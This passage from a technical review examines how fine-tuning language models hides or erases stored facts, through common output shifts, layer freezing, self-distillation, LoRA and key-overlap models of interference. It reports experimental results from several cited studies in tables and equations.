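Suppose the new facts place invented towns in various South American countries. Before the model learns which town belongs to which country, it learns that South American answers are more likely, and this shift also affects its answer to the question about Milan. Say the model's raw scores for that question were 9 for Italy, 6 for France and 3 for Peru, and the shift adds 7 to every South American country. Peru now has the highest score, 10. But Italy still scores higher than France, and subtracting the shift would restore the right answer. If the new answers came from all over the world, the errors would largely cancel in the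 average, leaving little shift.

The transformer behaved this way. At the lowest point it gave the right answer for only 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in group A's half. Subtracting the average change in the scores removed the collapse.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part of the state that identifies the particular fact. Let $s$ be the size of the shift, $\sigma$ the size of the particular part and $d$ the number of entries in the hidden state. Palit and colleagues derive

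$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The quantity $\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ measures the same for the particular parts. At first the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so $\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned them individually, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ turns positive while $\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ is close to zero, so the shift shrinks and the old facts reappear. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, and the collapse in the simple network was permanent.

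The later erosion comes instead from small changes specific to each old hidden state, which depend on how its key overlaps with the new keys. These changes accumulate, and nothing in the dynamics reverses them. In the simple network, blocking the shared direction at every step prevented the early collapse entirely, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts with the block and 51% without it. A restriction on training can therefore prevent the early drop without preserving more facts in the end.

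Palit and colleagues also measured how much each group of weights contributed to the shift, by returning one group at a time to its earlier values. In a transformer with both attention and feed-forward layers, the feed-forward weights accounted for 46% of the shift at the low point, the attention layers' value and output matrices for 47%, and their query and key matrices for 3%. So freezing only the feed-forward layers would probably leave a large part of the shift in place, and the attention layers might contribute more if only they could change. The measurement came after ordinary training, so it doesn't show what would happen with some layers frozen throughout.

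### Removing one direction from a pretrained model's updates

Palit and colleagues then tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. The old facts were 422 short statements, 87% of which the model completed correctly before fine-tuning. In separate runs, they taught it new facts about either invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

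At intervals during training, they copied the model and edited each of the 112 weight matrices in the copy's transformer blocks. From each matrix's total change since the start of training, they removed the top singular direction, the rank-one pattern that makes up the largest share of it. This direction accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random pattern of the same size.

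| New facts and training step | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, edited | New facts, unedited | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, step 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, step 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored most of the lost recall, and the random control changed nothing. Since the edit used no examples of the old facts, they must still have been in the weights. But the edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues checked this for the real products by comparing edited and unedited models with the same accuracy on the new facts. At 21% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model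 recalled 81%. At 34% accuracy, they recalled 88% and 73%, and at 66%, they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore improves recall of the old facts even when the models have learned the new ones equally well, though by less than the table suggests.

Without the edit, old facts partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people but kept declining when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues' explanation is that an invented person's name doesn't help predict their employer, so the shared direction soon stops being useful. A product's type does help predict its maker, as a car model does its carmaker, so the direction stays useful and training never removes it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the result comes from a single model of modest size.

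### Facts that finished models store but don't state

Other kinds of tests also find facts or abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt restored capabilities that a model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. Such a result is strong evidence against erasure, because changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

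In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model stored a fact, they gave it the original text preceding the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall without that text, they asked four questions, two in each direction (such as from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). A fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of the four. By these measures, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they stored but couldn't recall directly. This makes it more plausible that the lower PopQA scores of the Olmo 3 Instruct models came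 partly from losing written reasoning rather than facts.

Probing examines a model's hidden states instead of changing its prompt. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open chat models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was correct. To measure knowledge, they paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For example, two correct answers and three incorrect ones make six pairs, and a method that scores the correct answer higher in five of them gets 0.83.

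The classifier scored 40% higher on average, in relative terms, than the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. But the classifier only has to recognise a correct answer it is given, which is easier than producing one. A high score shows that the hidden states contain information about the answer, but it doesn't show that any prompt would get the model to produce it.

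Results from Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. show that finished models commonly store facts they don't state. Neither study set out to compare the same model before and after preference tuning, and the results don't show that tuning hid these facts. The models may never have been able to recall some of them.

Reinforcement learning can bring some hidden facts out. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that training two Qwen3 chat models on one set of facts improved their recall of other facts they had previously failed to produce. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) attributes such gains to reinforcement of the model's own rare correct answers. If so, the model must already produce the right answer occasionally, and the facts that never appeared in 1,000 samples would be very hard to reach. Both studies used reinforcement learning to improve factual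 recall, not to match people's preferences. Whether recall improves probably depends on what is rewarded, since PopQA scores in the Olmo 3 models fell during a reinforcement learning stage that mostly rewarded other things.

### What this suggests for preference tuning

Preference data often pushes many answers in the same direction, such as towards longer or more polite replies. In DPO, features that the preferred and rejected answers share largely cancel, leaving a consistent difference in style. This resembles the condition for a common shift, in which the errors on different examples point in the same direction instead of averaging out. Preference tuning therefore plausibly hides facts more than it erases them. This is an inference from the mechanism, because the experiments behind it used SFT on facts or tasks, not preference tuning.

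A shift in style could weaken the part of each hidden state that separates Italy from Greece by taking up more of the state's fixed length, even though it wouldn't favour Greece directly. A small change specific to Milan might then be enough to switch the answer to Greece. If facts were hidden this way, they might not come back by themselves, because a preference for a style keeps rewarding the shared direction throughout training, much as the product types did in OLMo 2.

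The effect may be smaller in preference tuning than in these experiments. Preference tuning teaches few new facts, and Zheng and colleagues found little forgetting when there was little new material. The output constraint in RLHF and DPO, which plain SFT lacks, may also keep the shift small.

If preference tuning hides facts through a common shift, freezing the layers that store those facts will help only to the extent that it also stops the other layers from producing the shift. Preventing the shift could also remove some of the style that developers want. In OLMo 2, removing the top direction at step 400 restored 32 points of recall on old facts in the run with invented people, but lowered accuracy on the new facts by 50 points.

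A direct test would be to take the checkpoints from before and after DPO, train each briefly on short factual questions unrelated to a held-out set of known facts, and compare how well they recall that set. Equal scores would mean the facts had only been hidden. Running the same test on a model tuned with some layers frozen would show whether freezing had prevented erasure, hiding or neither. The nearest existing result is from Hui and colleagues, who found that Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model scored higher on TriviaQA after training on unrelated tasks. Many of the missing answers were evidently still in its weights, though the higher score may only reflect a change in how the model worded its answers.

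## Controlled experiments on which layers to freeze

Zheng and colleagues froze layers by depth and tested facts about invented people. Kaplan and colleagues froze layers by type and tested real facts that a pretrained model already knew, so theirs is the most direct test of whether freezing protects known facts. Their study and the two related studies discussed here all used SFT, and none included preference tuning.

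### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Kaplan and colleagues measure what a model knows with SliCK, a method that asks each question repeatedly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues developed it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They put each question to the model after 10 different sets of four sample questions with answers. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. The pattern of correct answers among these 170 determines the question's category.

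| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result |
| Maybe known | Some correct, some wrong | Any result |
| Weakly known | All wrong | At least one correct |
| Unknown | All wrong | All wrong |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes said Belmopan, so the fact counted as "maybe known".

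Gekhman and colleagues used these categories to test whether teaching a model new facts damages its existing knowledge. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown facts in each set. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset of questions such as "Where was X born?" generated from database entries. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions.

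The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes over the training data), when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did almost no harm, since removing them barely changed the result. By epoch 50 the model had memorised everything and its test accuracy had dropped. A simple regression described the pattern well:

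$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for that mixture also fell 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at epoch 50.

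The damage was much larger when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at epoch 50. When every example was highly known, it went from 98.7% to 98.4%. Unknown examples also reduced accuracy on kinds of questions absent from the training data, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at 3.0 compared with 8.3.

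Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the damage without restricting any parameters, either by stopping training early or by dropping the unknown examples. Changing the answers to those examples to "I don't know" also helped. After this change, accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% from the early stopping point to epoch 50, but the model declined to answer more than 40% of the questions. All these results come from one model.

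### Training one part of the model at a time

Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt this experiment with open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They kept four kinds of questions from EntityQuestions: a place's country, a place's capital, a work's language and a work's country of origin. The training data contained 8,000 highly known facts, used to teach the model the question format, and 8,000 unknown facts, used to measure how much new knowledge it learned. The held-out known facts were all highly known.

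Under full fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy didn't fall.

They then trained one part of the model at a time and froze the rest. The parts included the four attention matrices and the three matrices in each feed-forward layer. Of these three, the "gate" and "up" matrices detect features in the vector at each position, and the "down" matrix turns those features into a change to the vector.

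| Parts trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrices | 0.6% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Key matrices | 0.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Value matrices | 0.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Output matrices | 0.6% | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| All attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward down matrices | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward gate and up matrices | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
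| All feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Everything, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on the held-out facts close to its level before fine-tuning. Training only the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy as much as training the whole model did.

Kaplan and colleagues think forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, whichever layers learn them. They attribute the benefit of freezing the feed-forward layers to the attention layers learning almost none of the new facts on their own, rather than to the protection of facts stored in the feed-forward layers. The last row of the table supports this reading. When the data contained no unknown facts, training every parameter kept more of the held-out facts than any of the frozen versions did, so changing the feed-forward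 layers isn't harmful in itself.

Accuracy on the held-out facts does not fall as steadily with the number of new facts learned as Kaplan and colleagues claim. The model with trainable down matrices learned 14 times as many new facts as the one with trainable query matrices, yet scored 1.7 points higher on the held-out facts. The models in which only the query or value matrices were trainable also scored lowest on the known facts in their training data, so they probably learned the question format less well rather than forgetting more.

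The number of trainable parameters could also matter, though it can't be the whole explanation. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, report that a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters has about 5.7 billion in its feed-forward layers and 0.8 billion in its attention layers. If the smaller Qwen model has similar proportions, training the larger parts in the table generally taught it more new facts. But Kaplan and colleagues also trained LoRA matrices of rank 16 on every layer, and the model learned about 95% of the unknown facts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA of that rank would train only about 40 million parameters, a twentieth of the number in the attention layers.

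Early stopping would have done about as well as freezing in this experiment. Full fine-tuning reached 93% on the held-out facts after an epoch or two, when the model had learned the format but few of the unknown facts. Attention-only training finished at 93.1%. However, freezing spares the developer from finding the right moment to stop, which is harder when the data mix many tasks that take different times to learn.

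If forgetting comes from learning new facts, the value of freezing in preference tuning depends on how many unfamiliar facts the preference data contain. Preferred answers can include such facts, especially when a different model wrote the answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their findings may apply to DPO for this reason, but they leave testing this to future work. If the data contain few unfamiliar facts, full fine-tuning may do little harm to well-known facts, so there would be little forgetting for freezing to prevent.

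### Larger models and less certain facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the held-out facts to about 85%, compared with 95% to 97% when the data contained no unknown facts. Training only the attention layers no longer prevented this loss, but training a single kind of attention matrix, such as the key, value or output matrices, still did. Kaplan and colleagues give no scores for the frozen versions of these models, so it isn't clear how badly attention-only training failed.

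This failure fits their explanation. The attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model contain more than half as many parameters as the entire smaller model, so they may have had enough capacity to learn the new facts by themselves. The failure also means that freezing the feed-forward layers won't work for every model. How much to freeze depends on the model's size, and probably also on the learning rate and the length of training.

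The main results are also limited to highly known facts, which made up 47% of the questions on which Kaplan and colleagues assessed the small model. Another 32% were maybe known and 5% weakly known.

Accuracy fell more on maybe-known facts than on highly known ones. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on maybe-known facts from about 64% to 43%, but accuracy ended at about 60% when the data contained no unknown facts. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts, compared with 11 to 12 on highly known ones.

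Weakly known facts showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy on them started at about 15% and stayed at about 14% when the training data included unknown facts, but fell to about 4% when the data contained only highly known facts. The model therefore lost most of its correct answers on weakly known facts even though training taught it nothing new. This group has only about 190 questions, so the fall was from about 28 correct answers to 8.

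One possible reason is that training on facts for which the model's first choice of answer is right teaches it to commit more firmly to its first choice, which is by definition wrong for weakly known facts. Kaplan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that such training strengthens a way of retrieving facts that suits only the well-known ones. The earlier PaLM experiment is consistent with these explanations. At the early stopping point, accuracy on weakly known questions was 9.0% after training on highly known facts alone and 14.1% after training on the natural mixture of all four categories.

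Kaplan and colleagues don't report how freezing affects weakly known facts. If freezing works only by keeping the model from learning new facts, it may preserve weakly known facts no better than removing the new facts from the training data did. Tests such as PopQA include many questions about obscure people and places, so weakly known facts could account for some of the changes in PopQA scores after preference tuning.

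### Penalties, LoRA and self-distillation

With attention-only training, a model keeps its old facts but learns hardly any new ones. To see whether a model could do both, Kaplan and colleagues compared several methods on the same 16,000 training examples and the small Qwen model. The table shows each method's results at the best setting they tried.

| Method | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts |
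|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| L2 penalty towards an earlier copy | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Neither the L2 penalty nor weight decay, which shrinks all the weights towards zero, helped much. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and LoRA did slightly better but still lost about 10 points from the peak of 93%. Strengthening the EWC penalty raised accuracy on the held-out facts to 86.9% but cut the share of unknown facts learned to 44.4%.

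The LoRA trial covered only two ranks. At rank 16, the model kept 81.4% of the held-out facts, so the smaller update caused slightly more forgetting.

Self-distillation lost only about 2 points. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on the known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format. They then froze a copy of that model as the reference and continued training on all the data with this loss:

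$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\mathrm{ref}}_j/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\Big)\right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss, and $M$ is the set of token positions in an example. The vectors $z^{\mathrm{ref}}_j$ and $z_j$ are the reference model's and the new model's scores for every possible token at position $j$, which the softmax function converts to probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 gives more weight to the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

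It may seem odd that a model can learn new facts under this loss. The penalty applies to the training questions themselves, including those about unknown facts, for which the reference gives wrong answers. A short calculation for a one-token answer shows why it can. Let $y$ be the correct answer, let $q(v)$ be the reference's probability for an answer $v$, and set $\tau = 1$ for simplicity. The combined loss is lowest when the new model's probabilities are

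$$p(v) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[v = y] + \lambda\, q(v)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Suppose the reference guesses that an unfamiliar town is in France with probability 0.6, Italy with 0.3 and Greece with 0.1, and the correct answer is Greece. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece towards 1 and the other countries towards 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at 0.55 for Greece, 0.30 for France and 0.15 for Italy. Greece is now the model's first choice, so the model has learned the fact, but France is still twice as likely as Italy. Training has had to change the model's predictions much less. (At $\tau = 0.5$ the penalty is somewhat weaker, and Greece would get about 0.61.)

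A smaller $\lambda$ led to more forgetting, while a $\lambda$ of 1.5 considerably slowed the learning of new facts. In a run with invented place names, constraining only the 76 likeliest tokens at each position worked as well as constraining the whole vocabulary, but constraining 76 random tokens gave no benefit. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of weight penalties to overlap between new and old facts inside the model, which those penalties do not account for.

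Using a copy saved before any fine-tuning as the reference gave the worst accuracy on the held-out facts, probably because that copy hadn't yet learned the question format. The usual reference in preference tuning, the SFT model, resembles the reference that worked better, so the KL term in RLHF may already give some of the protection that self-distillation adds to SFT. However, RLHF applies that term to answers generated by the model being trained. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test their method in RLHF or combine it with freezing.

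### The test on Alpaca

The Alpaca experiment uses data closer to what developers train chat models on than questions about capitals and countries, because most of its examples are ordinary instructions and any facts are part of the answers. To test recall, Kaplan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B pick out the examples that contained facts, then turned those facts into short questions. They set aside 1,000 questions for testing, of which 229 were highly known to the small Qwen model, so each highly known question changes accuracy on that group by about 0.4 percentage points.

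| Epoch | Full SFT | Self-distillation | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 86.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

At the end, the attention-only model answered 15 more questions correctly than the full SFT model and two more than the self-distillation model. With 229 questions, the sampling error on a single score is about 2.5 points, so we can't tell which of the two remedies is better. Their advantage over full SFT is more believable because it appears at both epoch 4 and epoch 5.

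Full SFT did best of all at epoch 3, and almost all of its factual loss came in epoch 4. Stopping at epoch 3 would have kept as many facts as either remedy did by the end, but a developer would need a factual test to know when to stop. Kaplan and colleagues compared answer quality at epoch 4 because full SFT and self-distillation did best then, but full SFT had already lost the facts by that point.

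Self-distillation avoided the drop in answer quality seen with attention-only training at epoch 4. On 200 AlpacaEval instructions, the judge model preferred the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for full SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training. But attention-only training had scored 50.3% at epoch 2, when its factual accuracy was 85.2%. Freezing may therefore reduce answer quality less than the epoch 4 comparison suggests, although picking the best of several noisy scores biases the comparison in the method's favor. The untrained model's score varied from 37.8% to 39.8% across three evaluations.

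The factual test may be flawed. Its questions came from Alpaca examples, and Kaplan and colleagues kept the questions out of training but did not make clear whether they also removed the source examples. If the examples stayed in, training repeated some of the tested facts in another form, which might explain part of the early rise in accuracy and would make the test less sensitive to forgetting.

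### Skills instead of facts

Preference tuning is mostly meant to change how a model answers, so freezing must still let the model learn new behaviour. Zhu and colleagues tested this with models that take images as well as text. They used SFT to teach each model five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. After each stage, they tested the model on eight other benchmarks, including questions about charts, documents and science diagrams.

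The table below shows changes in percentage points. "Learned" is the average gain on each skill just after training on it, and "other tests" is the average change on the eight benchmarks at the end of the sequence. All rows concern only the language model, not the part that processes images.

| Parts trained | LLaVA-OneVision 7B: learned / other tests | LLaVA-NeXT 8B: learned / other tests | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: learned / other tests |
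|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Feed-forward layers | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Feed-forward gate and up matrices | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Training only the attention layers preserved most of the old abilities in all three models while still letting them learn a lot. When LLaVA-OneVision trained on clocks alone, its accuracy at telling the time rose by 56 points from 1.1%, and its average on the other tests fell by 0.1. Attention layers learned almost no new facts in the small Qwen model, but they could evidently learn new skills in these models. LLaVA-NeXT still lost 7.7 points on its old abilities, though training its whole language model caused a loss more than four times as large.

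Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the forgetting to a shift in the kinds of words the models produce. Learning to count made the models with trained feed-forward layers more likely to produce numbers in unrelated captions, and one described a picture by saying how many photos were in it. Across training steps and methods, the models more likely to produce numbers scored lower on the other tests, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Scores partly recovered when the next task called for different kinds of answers, so the abilities weren't gone. Training only the attention layers produced little of this shift, as did training the feed-forward layers with self-distillation. Limiting the shift could be a drawback in preference tuning, where a change in style is often the goal.

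Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the down matrices, which write most directly to the model's output, when training the feed-forward layers. The results for facts support this advice less strongly. The small Qwen model kept 91.8% of the held-out facts when only the down matrices were trained, compared with 88.3% when only the gate and up matrices were trained, but it also learned fewer new facts when only the down matrices were trained.

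This study is only indirect evidence about factual recall, because most of its tests supply an image that contains the information needed to answer. It also isn't fully independent support for the Qwen results, because it shares two authors, including Zhu, with the study by Kaplan and colleagues.

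## Why a small update can still disturb stored facts

Freezing the feed-forward layers protected the well-known facts of a small Qwen model but not those of two larger models, and LoRA prevented only about a third of the small model's loss. Some simple models of how a network stores facts help explain why old answers can change even when most weights stay frozen or training adjusts very few numbers.

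### A frozen readout does not fix the answer

Take a network with two weight matrices. The input matrix $W_1$ turns a question $x$ into a hidden state, and the readout matrix $W_2$ turns the hidden state into a score for each possible answer:

$$\text{scores} = W_2 W_1 x.$$

Suppose the hidden state for "Which country is Milan in?" is (0.9, 0.4). The readout takes Italy's score from the first number and Greece's from the second, so Italy scores 0.5 higher. Even if the readout is then frozen, training the input matrix on something else can change this hidden state. If it moves to (0.7, 0.9), the network answers "Greece".

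In general, training the input matrix changes the scores by $W_2\,\Delta W_1\,x$. This is zero only if the hidden state does not change or moves in a direction that the readout maps to zero. If the input matrix is frozen and the readout is trained instead, the hidden state stays at (0.9, 0.4), but the scores computed from it may change.

Changes to the input matrix caused almost all of the collapse in recall that Palit and colleagues produced in their simple network. When recall was at its lowest, they undid only the part of those changes that acts on the component shared by all keys, and left the retrained readout as it was. Recall of the old facts returned almost completely. Freezing the readout would therefore probably have done little to prevent the collapse.

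### How learning one fact moves another

Kaplan and colleagues use a still simpler model, with a single matrix $W$, to explain why some new facts damage old ones and others don't. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output direction $u_y$. The matrix stores every fact as a key paired with an output direction, and the score of an answer comes from multiplying the three together:

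$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. If all the keys were at right angles to one another, a question about Milan would draw only on the Milan term of the sum. Real keys aren't at right angles, so the question also draws slightly on other facts.

Now train the model by SFT on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$. The loss is the negative log-probability of $a_j$, and its gradient with respect to the score of any answer $y$ is $p_y - \mathbf{1}[y = a_j]$, the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct answer and minus 0 for the rest. Applying the chain rule to $s_y = u_y^\top W k_{x_j}$ gives the change that one step makes at learning rate $\eta$:

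$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top, \qquad \bar u_j = \sum_y p_y(x_j)\,u_y.$$

The vector $\bar u_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, so the step moves the output towards the correct answer and away from what the model now predicts. The change has rank one, because it is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. Its effect on the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ is

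$$u_y^\top \Delta W_j\, k_{x_h} = \underbrace{\eta\,u_y^\top(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)}_{\text{push towards } y}\;\times\;\underbrace{k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}}_{\text{overlap of the keys}}.$$

For keys of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The result depends on the old fact only through this overlap.

Suppose a model scores Italy 0.5 above Greece when asked which country Milan is in. It is then trained to place the invented town of Bergadena in Greece, which raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 1 on the Bergadena question. If the keys for the two questions have an overlap of 0.7, Greece also gains 0.7 on the Milan question. Italy's margin falls to −0.2, and the answer flips. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 0.1, and Italy still wins by 0.4.

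When the model learns many facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel, and their total grows like a random walk. For $M$ new facts, its typical size depends on $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps with the old key. Kaplan and colleagues measure the disturbance, up to a constant, by

$$D_h = \eta\sqrt{S_h/d}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}\big)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Their rough rule is that the model becomes more likely to forget an old fact as $D_h$ grows in comparison with that fact's margin. With 10,000 new facts, overlaps of 0.7 give $S_h = 4{,}900$ and overlaps of 0.1 give 100, so the typical disturbance is seven times larger in the first case. A fact with a small margin is easier to overturn, which fits the larger losses on facts that the model had only "maybe known".

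### Invented places with more or less familiar names

To test the role of overlap, Kaplan and colleagues used SFT to teach the small Qwen model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some names recombined tokens from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was the same for both kinds of name, and the places were randomly assigned to real countries in roughly equal numbers.

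The model learned all the new facts in every run, whether there were a thousand of them or a million. At a million facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 percentage points. The random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The results were similar when invented country names or random labels replaced the real countries. A million name-like places then lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

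These results count against two other explanations. One is that new facts displaced old ones because the model was running out of capacity, and the other is that the training taught the model to guess when it lacked the answer. In either case, a million identifiers should have done as much damage as a million names.

Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with fragments of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for these names and its vectors for real cities. They also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise cities from the vectors, and it gave real cities an average probability of 0.91. The last column of the table shows the loss after training on 10,000 facts of each kind.

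| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. The similarity ranking appeared again in two smaller repetitions, but the probe's ranking appeared in only one of them. Replacing tokens removes spelling that the invented names share with real ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar internal vectors from that of shared spelling. It also covers only one kind of fact in one small model.

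The internal vectors of the held-out places moved more when the new places had name-like labels than when they had identifiers. In a middle layer, the vectors drifted by about 5% (measured as one minus the cosine) during the first epoch of every run, probably because the model was learning the question format. The drift stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with name-like labels.

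### The condition for exact protection

The overlap formula also shows what an update must do to leave an old fact alone. Before training, the matrix turns the old key $k$ into $Wk$. Afterwards it gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,k = Wk + \Delta W\,k,$$

so the output is unchanged exactly when $\Delta W\,k = 0$. To protect many old facts at once, put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and require $\Delta W K_0 = 0$. *AlphaEdit* (2024), a method for rewriting individual facts in a model, imposes this condition by projection: it removes from each update the part that acts on the old keys.

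Suppose Milan's key is (1, 0) and Bergadena's is (0.7, 0.714), so that both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.7. An ordinary update for Bergadena with a push of 1 acts along Bergadena's key, moving the Bergadena scores by 1 and the Milan scores by 0.7. Projection removes the part of the update along Milan's key and leaves (0, 0.714). The update then leaves the Milan scores unchanged and moves the Bergadena scores by $0.714^2$, or about 0.51.

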